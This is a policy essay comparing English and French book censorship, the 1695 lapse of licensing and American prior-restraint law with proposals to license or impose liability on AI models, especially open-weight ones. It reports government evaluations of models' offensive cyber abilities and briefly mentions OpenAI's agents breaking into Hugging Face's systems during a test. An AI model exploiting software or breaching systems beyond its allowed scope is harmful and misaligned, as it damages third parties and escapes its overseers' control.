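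France had a much larger problem, because publishers in Amsterdam, Geneva and other cities printed in French for French readers. The historian Robert Darnton reconstructed the route of forbidden books from the letters of one such firm, the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, founded in 1769 just beyond the French border. The firm shipped books as unbound sheets and could hide the pages of a forbidden title among those of a harmless one. A wagon carried a crate of sheets to a village near the frontier, where a smuggler known as an insurer took charge of it. His porters carried the sheets over the Jura mountains in packs and could be sent to the galleys if customs officers caught them. An agent on the French side repacked the sheets and sent them to a provincial bookseller.

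For a fee, the insurer promised to refund the value of anything customs officers seized. Nobody has a full count of seizures, but the fee gives a rough upper limit on the share of loads seized. For example, an insurer who charged 15 percent of a load's value would have lost money if officers seized more than 15 percent of his loads, even before he paid his porters. The insurers and booksellers took their share of the profit, while the Neuchâtel firm struggled to collect its debts and nearly went bankrupt in the 1780s.

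In June 1783 the French foreign minister, Vergennes, ordered importers to send all foreign books to Paris for inspection, even those going from Switzerland to Lyon. Darnton found that this did more damage to the trade than years of chasing smugglers. The detour made lawful imports slow and expensive, which also hindered the forbidden books that had been hidden among them. A strict state could therefore hurt offshore printers, but doing so also hurt its own booksellers.

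People who invoke this history for AI usually choose the *Encyclopédie* as their example. Louis XV banned it in 1759, but its publishers finished the text in secret and printed a false Neuchâtel address on it. In the 1770s, publishers in Geneva, Neuchâtel and Lausanne issued cheaper editions in smaller formats. *When Gatekeepers Panic* reports that about 25,000 sets were in circulation in Europe before 1789, compares the Swiss reprints to open-weight models, and concludes that French censorship "stopped nothing". But by its own account the ban was hardly strict, because the official in charge of the book trade protected the *Encyclopédie* and the state largely did not enforce the ban. The newsletter also concedes that censorship raised the price of access for about fifteen years. Whether a delay of that length counts as failure depends on what a government wanted to achieve with it.

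### Import controls and the weakest neighbour

The Act of 1662 tried to bring all foreign books in through the port of London, unless the bishops gave special permission to land them elsewhere. Nobody could open a package of them until the bishops' reader and someone from the Stationers' Company had arrived. The Act also banned imports of English-language books, a rule that a customs officer could apply without reading past the title page. The rule on packages worked less well. According to Macaulay, the Commons asked in 1695 how an officer could know that a box held books before opening it.

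Even well-run port inspections could not affect the supply of books printed abroad. An author banned by one government needed only one other place that would print his work. Suppose seven nearby states each have a 90 percent chance of refusing a book, and each decides independently. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. In practice the odds are worse for the censor, since every state that refuses leaves more customers for the one that accepts. That incentive would also strain a treaty among the seven.

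However, each copy of a book printed abroad had to cross the border, where an officer had some chance of finding it, whereas model weights can be downloaded without passing a border inspection.

### How far open models trail

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and Moonshot, which release capable models every few months. Developers in other countries build on these models. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

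Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs about as well. Using its own index, which combines many tests, the research institute Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had estimated the lag at about three months the previous October.

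For cyberattacks the lag seems to be somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran in July 2026 on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged by 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

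These tests differ too much to show whether the lag is shrinking, and they may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and argues that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show, perhaps because developers can train towards a test they can see. If so, Epoch's general figure of four months might be closer to eight. AISI used its own tests, so this correction may not apply to its results.

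Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference in what attackers can do with the models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's July open-weight model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the simulated company had no one defending it. AISI warns that its July figures cannot predict how soon an open model will match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

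### What it takes to copy and run one

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At four bits per parameter, the file is about 1.4 terabytes. It fits on one ordinary hard drive and can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over three hours, so it is much easier to move than the books that porters carried over the Jura.

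Running the model is harder. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them, and an operator would probably use three servers with eight chips each. Few people could do this at home, but a company or a criminal gang could rent the servers. Once the servers are running, using the model is cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. An attacker who rents servers therefore waits some months for a given ability, and one with a gaming computer may wait up to a year.

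### American policy on open and foreign weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights. It found too little evidence of danger to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* describes a January 2025 rule that instead restricted exports of the weights of certain closed models. In May 2024, an analyst quoted in Verdict's *Will US export curbs on proprietary AI models be effective?* had asked what such a rule could achieve while other companies were giving their weights away. The Trump administration rescinded the rule within months.

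In 2025, after the success of DeepSeek, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing AI technology from China (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*). Of the AI proposals, this is the closest to the 1662 ban on foreign books in English. *While China shares AI beyond the Great Firewall, Congress builds a Great Paywall*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Hill, objected that such a bill would stop American developers from even studying a model like DeepSeek's. Locke had made much the same complaint on behalf of scholars who wanted Dutch editions of the classics.

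The CHINA FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, is narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would protect government systems from a flawed or compromised Chinese model, but it would not stop an attacker from using the same model against them.

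The voluntary review framework set up under Executive Order 14409 does not fill the gap either, because it leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article gives a reason for caution about import bans. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

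### China's proposed export licences

The Chinese government may restrict these models before any importing country does. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that a developer would need a licence to export a large model's weights if the model met any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on some public ranking. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The third is so loose that almost any well-known model might qualify. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), by contrast, describes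 the tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal category for sensitive information. The two readings would cover quite different numbers of models.

Some AI technologies could not leave China at all. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists among them AI systems that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or core government systems. The commerce ministry says one reason for the controls is to prevent such attacks, while ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property.

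China's draft export controls leave a good deal of room for open-weight models. They don't cover anything already public, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect. The government also promises automatic licences for some open-source exports. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could still use Chinese AI services over the internet. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since October.

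Companies seem to have reacted already. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before releasing them, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. This evidence fits well with the columnist Catherine Thorbecke's argument in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, without doing so.

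### What four to seven months buys

Suppose that on 1 January an American developer finishes a model that can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software hospitals use. The law requires the developer to get a licence before offering the model to the public. While officials review it, they let only hospital security teams use it. No such law binds foreign developers, and one of them publishes the weights of an equally capable model four to seven months later.

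If the security teams fix a constant share r of the remaining flaws each month, 1,000 × (1 − r)ᵗ flaws are left after t months.

| Share fixed each month | Flaws left after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 903 | 815 | 698 |
| 20% | 640 | 410 | 210 |
| 50% | 250 | 63 | 8 |

The delay helps a lot if a team fixes half its remaining flaws every month, but does little for a team that fixes a twentieth. Funding slow hospitals to fix flaws faster could therefore do more good than lengthening the delay. Hospitals that started with 1,000 flaws would have 410 left after four months if they fixed 20 percent a month, but 250 left after two months if they fixed 50 percent.

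Early access for defenders matters just as much. If the law made hospitals wait out the 60-day review like everyone else, a four-month lag would leave them two months to fix flaws. Fixing 20 percent of the remaining flaws each month, they would still have 640 open when the foreign model arrived, instead of 410. A licence that treats all users alike can leave defenders worse off than no licence, unless the review also keeps the model from attackers who would have got past its safeguards. A developer can also give defenders access first without any law, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

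A flaw remains open until users install the repair, but the table counts it as closed once the repair exists. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so hospitals that install updates slowly would gain less than the table suggests.

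The foreign model does not end the defenders' advantage, because leading models keep improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of cyber task a leading model can handle, measured in human working time, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that defenders' models can handle tasks 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as attackers' open models can. Defenders get a new head start with each new leading model, but they have to use every head start before open models catch up.

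### Is national licensing futile?

The argument for futility is right about copying. Once a foreign developer publishes weights, no import rule will keep them from a determined attacker.

The argument is weaker when applied to production. Any of the dozens of printers in L'Estrange's London could have worked as well in Leiden, and Vergennes could not have persuaded every town from Amsterdam to Lausanne to stop printing in French. By contrast, only a handful of companies publish open models near the frontier. Most of them are in China, and they need large clusters of chips to train their next models. A government worried about open weights therefore most needs an agreement with China.

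China has some reason to agree, since its ministry says it fears attacks by "non-state actors" and Chinese hospitals run vulnerable software too. It also has reason to refuse, because open models have won Chinese companies customers and influence in countries that cannot build their own, much as French censorship sent business to Swiss printers. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which will help spread Chinese AI abroad. China might therefore accept limits on cyberattack abilities but reject any general limit on open weights. The Leiden case suggests that narrow requests do better, since James I got one press closed but Dutch printers went on producing English books for decades.

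An agreement with China could also push production elsewhere. The effect would be smaller than it was for printing, at least at first, because a new producer would need chips and staff in addition to a tolerant government. In Epoch's index of May 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open model from the previous August, scored 140.8. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, open models would probably fall some months further behind before anyone replaced those companies.

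A licensing state would not need foreign consent to forbid large websites to distribute an unapproved model, or cloud companies to offer it as a service. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud, so such a rule would reach most ordinary businesses. Moonshot uses this kind of control for commercial ends in Kimi K3's licence, which requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. But criminals would move to private servers or foreign clouds, and AISI notes that nobody can monitor copies there. The rule would also take the model away from defenders who, like Hugging Face, had found a good use for it.

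A government can defend a national licence that it expects only to cause delay, provided it has a use for the time. Louis XV gained fifteen years but had no plan for using them. Software companies can repair thousands of flaws in half a year, and a hospital can install an update overnight. The same delay helps much less against biological weapons, because developing, testing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer than any lag that Epoch AI or AISI has measured.

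## From licences to liability after 1695

England stopped requiring licences for books in May 1695, when the Licensing Act expired. The government still punished authors and printers, but only after they had published. Many opponents of AI licensing want a similar arrangement, in which companies release models without permission and pay for any harm that follows.

### The contested renewal of 1693

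The Act came up for renewal in early 1693, just after Parliament had forced out the licenser Edmund Bohun. Its supporters put it into a bill that continued many expiring laws at once, so members could not vote against licensing without voting against the other laws too. Even so, the Commons passed the bill by only 99 votes to 80. Edward Clarke, John Locke's friend, counted the votes for the losing side.

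Some members of the House of Lords proposed letting a book appear without a licence if it carried the names of its author and printer. They lost, and protested that the Act left learning at the mercy of a "mercenary, and perhaps ignorant, Licenser". They also objected that officers could search a peer's house without anyone first giving evidence on oath. Kazan suspects the second complaint was their real concern.

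### The Commons' eighteen reasons

In January 1695 a Commons committee recommended renewing the Act again. The House ordered a new bill instead, and Clarke introduced one in March that had no compulsory licensing, no ban on imports and no limit on where printers could work. The Lords then tried to save the old Act by adding it to a separate bill that continued several expiring laws. (Kazan's account treats the two bills as one, but the Commons journal shows that the Lords amended the second.) On 17 April the Commons agreed on eighteen reasons for rejecting the amendment, and the Act expired when the session ended on 3 May.

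The Commons' first reason was that the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". They explained that the Act was titled as a measure to prevent seditious books but set no penalty for sedition. This is a narrower complaint than a finding that licensing had failed to stop sedition. Courts punished sedition under the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case, and could go on doing so without the Act. The Act's heavy penalties applied to other matters, in which the Commons thought neither Church nor State had any interest.

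About a dozen of the reasons concern trade. The Act set no deadline for inspecting imported books, so an importer could go bankrupt while his stock rotted at the customs house. It punished a binder for stitching a pirated book, although he could not know who owned the title. It required master printers to hire journeymen they had no work for. The Commons also objected to the registration rule because it prevented either House from ordering anything printed.

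Only two reasons concern how licensers judged books. The Act set no fee for a licence, which had allowed "great Oppression", and, as Locke had complained, it did not define the "offensive" books it banned. If James II had kept his throne, the Commons said, books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive. (The journal prints a stray "not" that reverses the point.)

Macaulay observed that members of Parliament complained about details and never discussed whether unlicensed printing was a good thing, and he concluded that they had no idea how much they were changing. Many later historians have agreed that the lapse was nearly an accident. Robertson (2020) disagrees in *Habermas and the English Public Sphere Reconsidered*, pointing out that Locke's memorandum, which circulated among Whig members, opposed censorship before publication on principle. Raymond Astbury's 1978 article on the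 renewal and lapse also emphasises Locke's influence. Kazan adds that most members had lived through the earlier lapse of 1679 and knew what an unlicensed press was like.

These arguments make an accident unlikely, but they don't show that most members shared Locke's principles, because a list of trade grievances could win votes from people who disagreed about censorship.

Party politics also weakened support for the Act. Elections were now due at least every three years, so neither Whigs nor Tories could be sure who would choose the next licenser. Both parties had learned from Fraser's and Bohun's time in the post what a hostile licenser could do.

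Kazan's own explanation is financial. The war with France made the government depend on loans from the public, and Parliament created the Bank of England in 1694 to help raise them. Lenders wanted reliable news about the war and the state's finances, which a restricted press could not supply. Clarke invested £2,000 in the Bank and Locke £500. The theory is plausible, but none of the eighteen reasons concerns public credit. It may better explain why later Parliaments tolerated an unlicensed press than why Parliament let the Act expire in 1695.

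Parliament tried again to regulate the press. In November 1695 Clarke and Robert Harley, a future chief minister, obtained leave to bring in a milder bill. It would have let a printer send each sheet to the licenser as he printed it, instead of getting a licence in advance. The Stationers wanted to keep their influence over the trade, the Church wanted more protection, and the Crown wanted to keep granting patents for books. The bill was one of nine press bills that members introduced between May 1695 and 1710, none of which passed the Commons.

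In 1697 the Commons ordered a bill to license all news after a newspaper, the *Flying Post*, printed a report that seemed to damage confidence in government bills. They also had the newspaper's printer arrested. But they rejected the bill before its second reading because, although they saw the harm a free press could do, "they knew not where to fix the Power of Restraint".

Because the Act had an end date, its critics could end licensing by keeping their opponents from agreeing on a replacement, without needing a majority for a free press. An AI licensing law that needed regular renewal would give its critics the same advantage, whereas critics of a permanent law would need a majority to repeal it.

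### Newspapers, libel and taxes

The press grew quickly. At the start of 1695 the official *London Gazette* was the only newspaper, but by the end of the year it had three widely read competitors, the *Post Boy*, the *Flying Post* and the *Post Man*. By 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week. Printers also moved into towns where the Act had forbidden them to work, reaching Bristol by May 1695, Shrewsbury in 1696 and Exeter in 1698. By the mid-1720s there were about two dozen provincial newspapers.

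After 1695, the government relied mainly on prosecuting seditious libel, according to Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005). Truth was no defence to the charge. Juries usually decided only whether the accused had published the words, and judges decided whether the words were seditious. Daniel Defoe pleaded guilty in 1703 over *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, a satire that mimicked an extreme churchman. The court fined him, sent him to prison and made him stand in the pillory three times. Robert Harley then arranged his release and employed him to write in support of the government.

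Ministers could also use the law of treason. In 1693 the Crown prosecuted William Anderton, who had printed pamphlets supporting the exiled James II. Anderton argued that printing could not amount to plotting the king's death. The judge replied that writing had long counted as an act of treason and that printing was an even plainer one. The Crown executed Anderton. Kazan suggests that the successful prosecution made the government less anxious to renew the Licensing Act two years later. In 1719 the Crown hanged John Matthews, a young printer, over a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts.

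The years between 1679 and 1685, when the Act was not in force, show how well punishment after publication could silence the press. In March 1681 there were 23 periodicals, many of them hostile to the court. Charles II went after the opposition press with proclamations, trials and propaganda. By August 1684 only four periodicals remained, including a list of London deaths and a scientific journal. Yet the press of 1684 was free under the jurist William Blackstone's later definition of press liberty as freedom from restraint before publication.

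For decades, critics of licensing had suggested making printers identify themselves. Milton proposed in 1644 that every book should carry the printer's name, and Charles Blount suggested in 1679 that a book with its printer's and author's names should not need a licence. The failed amendment of 1693 proposed much the same thing. Such a rule would let an author publish without permission but make him easy to find if he broke the law. That would help courts punish genuine libels but also expose every honest critic of the government, which is why many authors chose to stay anonymous.

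The Stationers lost their monopoly when the Act expired and lobbied Parliament for a new law to protect their property. Parliament responded with the copyright statute of 1710. It gave authors, or those who bought their rights, the sole right to print a new book for 14 years, and authors who were still alive then got 14 more. Owners of the rights to existing books got 21 years. The statute addressed the Stationers' old complaint about copying without requiring anyone to approve a book's contents. Primary Sources on Copyright describes the Act of 1662 as the last time the state formally linked censorship to the Company's economic interests.

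In 1712 Parliament also taxed newspapers, at a halfpenny for a half-sheet or a penny for a whole sheet, and charged a shilling for each advertisement. The tax was the same for friends and critics of the government but hurt cheap papers most, and several closed. *The Spectator* doubled its price to twopence and stopped appearing before the end of the year.

### When to rely on liability

The economist Steven Shavell compares lawsuits with rules set in advance in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In his analysis, the choice depends on who understands the risk, whether the person who causes the harm can pay for it, how likely the victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

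Liability works best when those who create a risk understand it better than officials do, because they can then find the cheapest way to reduce it. Bohun defended licensing on these grounds, arguing that without licensers, printers and booksellers would have to judge what was fit to print, that they knew less than licensers did, and that they would plead ignorance when something went wrong. AI developers cannot plead ignorance so easily, since they usually know their own models better than any official does. But security agencies know more about which attacks foreign governments are planning. For some risks, neither side knows enough. For example, OpenAI presumably didn't expect its internal test to end with a break-in at Hugging Face.

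The threat of a lawsuit is also weak if victims are unlikely to sue because the harm to each is small, appears years later or has no identifiable cause. A printer's name on a pamphlet solved part of this problem by identifying someone to sue. Developers that host their models can keep records that connect a user to an attack. But if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private server, the hospital he attacked may never learn which model he used, or which developer to sue.

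A court acts only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless companies alike. Lawsuits therefore cost less than inspections as a way to control thousands of small AI products that rarely hurt anyone. But there are few frontier developers, so inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the damage that one might cause.

### A company that cannot pay

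Suppose a company with assets A has a probability p of causing an accident that does harm H. A court can collect at most the smaller of A and H, so the company expects to lose p × min(A, H), while society as a whole expects to lose p × H. The table shows how much of the harm companies of two sizes would pay for.

| Harm, H | Share paid by a company with $100 billion | Share paid by a company with $1 billion |
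|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $10 billion | 100% | 10% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, the large company ignores nine-tenths of the harm. If a $1 trillion disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, society expects to lose $1 billion a year, but the company expects to lose only $100 million. A safety measure that removes the risk for $300 million a year would leave society $700 million a year better off on average. It would leave the company $200 million a year worse off, so a company that cares only about money won't adopt it.

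A developer can pay victims only from the assets it has left after an accident. Its stock market value overstates what they could collect, because its shares might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars today and almost nothing the day after a disaster.

The same calculation supports liability for smaller disasters. The FRONTIER Act counts $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe, and the largest developers could pay that in full, so the calculation does not require them to hold a licence for a risk of that size. A start-up with a few million dollars could not pay, so this reasoning does not apply to it, yet many proposals exempt small companies.

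### Dickinson's case for the common law

Dickinson argues that existing law can already deal with most harm from AI, because fraud, negligence and defamation do not depend on which tool someone used. When ChatGPT falsely said that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had gone to prison for bribery, the new element was that a machine had written the statement. Drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, Dickinson explains that a company can be liable if it designed the system defectively, or if it learned of the false statement and kept publishing it.

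He concedes that fault can be hard to find. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to tell which part of the software was responsible. Courts could then leave the loss with the victim, who can insure against it. They could instead hold the maker liable without proof of fault, as they already do for manufacturing defects, or presume carelessness when that kind of accident rarely happens without it. A federal court let Toyota owners go ahead with a lawsuit over sudden acceleration even though their expert could not identify the exact software bug. Another proposal, by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, is to compare an AI system's record with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause doing the same task.

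Dickinson thinks special laws age badly and attract lobbying. His example is elevators, which frightened the public in the nineteenth century. Courts handled accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, but legislatures added detailed rules anyway. Minnesota required licensed attendants, though only in cities of more than 50,000 people. A New York law of 1919 barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., supposedly for their health, and some women complained that its real purpose was to give their jobs to men.

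He would let new technology go ahead until it is shown to cause harm. His argument is strongest against fixed technical rules, because a compute threshold can be out of date within two or three years, whereas a duty to take reasonable care can become more demanding as safety methods improve.

However, some of the elevator laws he cites required safety clutches and automatic doors, which most passengers would now want. English history is also less reassuring than he suggests. Judges developed the offence of seditious libel without any statute aimed at printing, and it was broad enough to put Defoe in the pillory. General law can be as oppressive as special law if the offence is vague and the government chooses whom to prosecute.

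The more serious reply is that nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Dickinson's main examples are car crashes, false statements and deceptive websites, which companies can usually pay for. Courts also learn over a series of cases, which is too slow when a single accident could kill millions. Defenders of press licensing made a similar argument, though they were wrong about most of the books they feared. The Lord Chancellor told Parliament in 1679 that it was better to prevent offences than to punish offenders. A writer quoted by Robertson complained in 1699 that penal laws act too late, perhaps after "the Infection is propagated".

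### Insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance would let a company pay more in damages. If a company with $100 billion also had to carry $50 billion of cover, it could pay for 15 percent of a $1 trillion disaster instead of 10 percent. An insurer would have its own money at risk, so it might inspect the company and charge more for careless work. The Act of 1662 gave printers a similar financial reason to obey by requiring a £300 bond.

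Insurers also have limited assets, and nuclear power shows the limits of relying on insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a common fund if any reactor has a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, which would cover less than 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Congress decides what to do about any damage that these don't cover.

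The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's actual loss, for accidents that came close to being much worse. Suppose a risky practice has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the company can pay only $100 billion, the remaining $900 billion is uncovered, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $90 million. To make the company take this risk into account, a court would have to add $9 billion to the damages for the small accident, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $9 billion is also an expected loss of $90 million. The company could pay that amount, and could avoid it by being careful.

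The scheme has practical problems. Judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the actual loss. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, a $9 billion award would be 900 times the loss, so legislators would probably have to create a new penalty. Finally, the first serious accident might be the disaster itself.

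Weil's proposal addresses events like the breach at Hugging Face. The damage to one company was small compared with what the same agents might have done to a hospital network. In an ordinary lawsuit, OpenAI would be liable only for the damage that occurred.

Liability this heavy could also suppress useful products. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm people did with the weights it published, it would probably stop publishing them, and open-weight models would become scarce even though no official had banned them. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the developer had tested the model properly and whether releasing it made the harm much easier to cause.

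### Liability bills and disclosure laws

Legislators have had little success with new liability rules for AI. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, and the state's attorney general could have sued those that did not. In his veto message of September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

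In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish information about how the systems work. Like the other pending bills, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

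The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. To help victims who could not see how an AI system worked, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software and lets people claim for injuries and damaged property without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

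California, New York and Illinois have taken a middle course based on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

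The California and New York laws do not require an official to approve a model, so they resemble the old proposal to make every printer put his name on his books. They also help with two of the problems Shavell identified, because officials learn more about the risks and a victim can compare what a developer did with what it promised. An audit helps further, because an outsider checks whether the developer's account is true.

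Disclosure does not ensure that a company can pay for the harm it causes. The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the law's heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these companies, the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, much less than the cost of delaying a new model by a month.

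## Press licensing in American law on prior restraint

The Supreme Court has used English press licensing to decide what the First Amendment forbids, so in American constitutional law it is a precedent in a fairly strict sense. The amendment, ratified in 1791, bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, and courts now apply it to the states too. A law that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, and judges are more suspicious of it than of a law that punishes people after they publish. The rule against prior restraint matters for AI licences only if a model, or part of one, counts as speech, which the courts have not settled.

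### From Blackstone to the Supreme Court

William Blackstone, from whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* many early American lawyers learned the law, wrote in 1769 that the liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". In a footnote he traced licensing from the Star Chamber to the expiry of the 1662 Act. He thought licensing let one man decide every dispute in learning, religion and government according to his own prejudices. But he saw nothing wrong with punishing people for improper books after publication.

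Americans soon disagreed about whether the First Amendment protected more than freedom from prior restraint. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* describes the founders' idea of free speech as freedom from prior restraint and from criminal punishment, except for seditious libel. Congress used that exception in 1798 when it criminalized false and malicious criticism of the government. James Madison replied in 1800 that punishment could silence the press as effectively as a licenser could. Modern courts agree with Madison, but they have kept a special rule against prior restraints.

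The Supreme Court first used the rule against prior restraint to strike down a law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota allowed judges to close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near's *Saturday Press* had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, in openly antisemitic terms, and a judge ordered it to stop publishing. The Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes quoted Blackstone and wrote that making an editor satisfy a judge before he could publish again was censorship. He said the government could still block publication in a few cases, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Justice Pierce Butler, dissenting, read the same history differently. He pointed out that Minnesota had no licenser and had acted only against a paper that had already broken the law.

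Near's newspaper was already on sale, so the case also bears on the FRONTIER Act and other bills that would let the government halt a model. If a model's answers are speech, an order shutting it down because of what it might output next resembles the order against Near.

In *Lovell v. Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down a permit rule in Griffin, Georgia. Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, had handed out religious pamphlets there without the city manager's written permission. Chief Justice Hughes cited Milton and wrote that the struggle for press freedom "was primarily directed against the power of the licenser". He held that the right to publish includes the right to circulate, and that Lovell could ignore the permit rule and challenge it later because it was void on its face. His account is closer to Milton's than to that of the Commons in 1695, who complained mainly about trade,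 but the doctrine doesn't depend on why Parliament let the Licensing Act expire.

### What a permit system needs

The Court has allowed some systems of advance permission. In 1961 it let Chicago require cinemas to submit films to a censor, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) it explained how such a system must work. Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although Maryland admitted that its censors would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because, under the state's law, an exhibitor whose film was rejected had to go to court himself, could not show the film in the meantime, and had no assurance of a quick ruling.

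Under *Freedman*, a censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. The censor must then prove that the law does not protect the film, and the judge must decide promptly. The Act of 1662 would have failed this test because it set no deadline and allowed no appeal. The Court indicated what counts as prompt in 1971, when it read time limits into a customs law on obscene imports, giving officials 14 days to start a case and courts 60 more to finish it.

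A permit law is also unconstitutional if it gives an official too much discretion. The city of Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide whether newspapers could put vending boxes on the pavement, on any terms he thought necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) the Court struck this down without requiring evidence that he had abused the power, because an editor who needs the mayor's permission every year may soften his criticism, and courts can't review what he leaves out. The rule covers only permits closely connected with expression, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary building permit, even for a newspaper.

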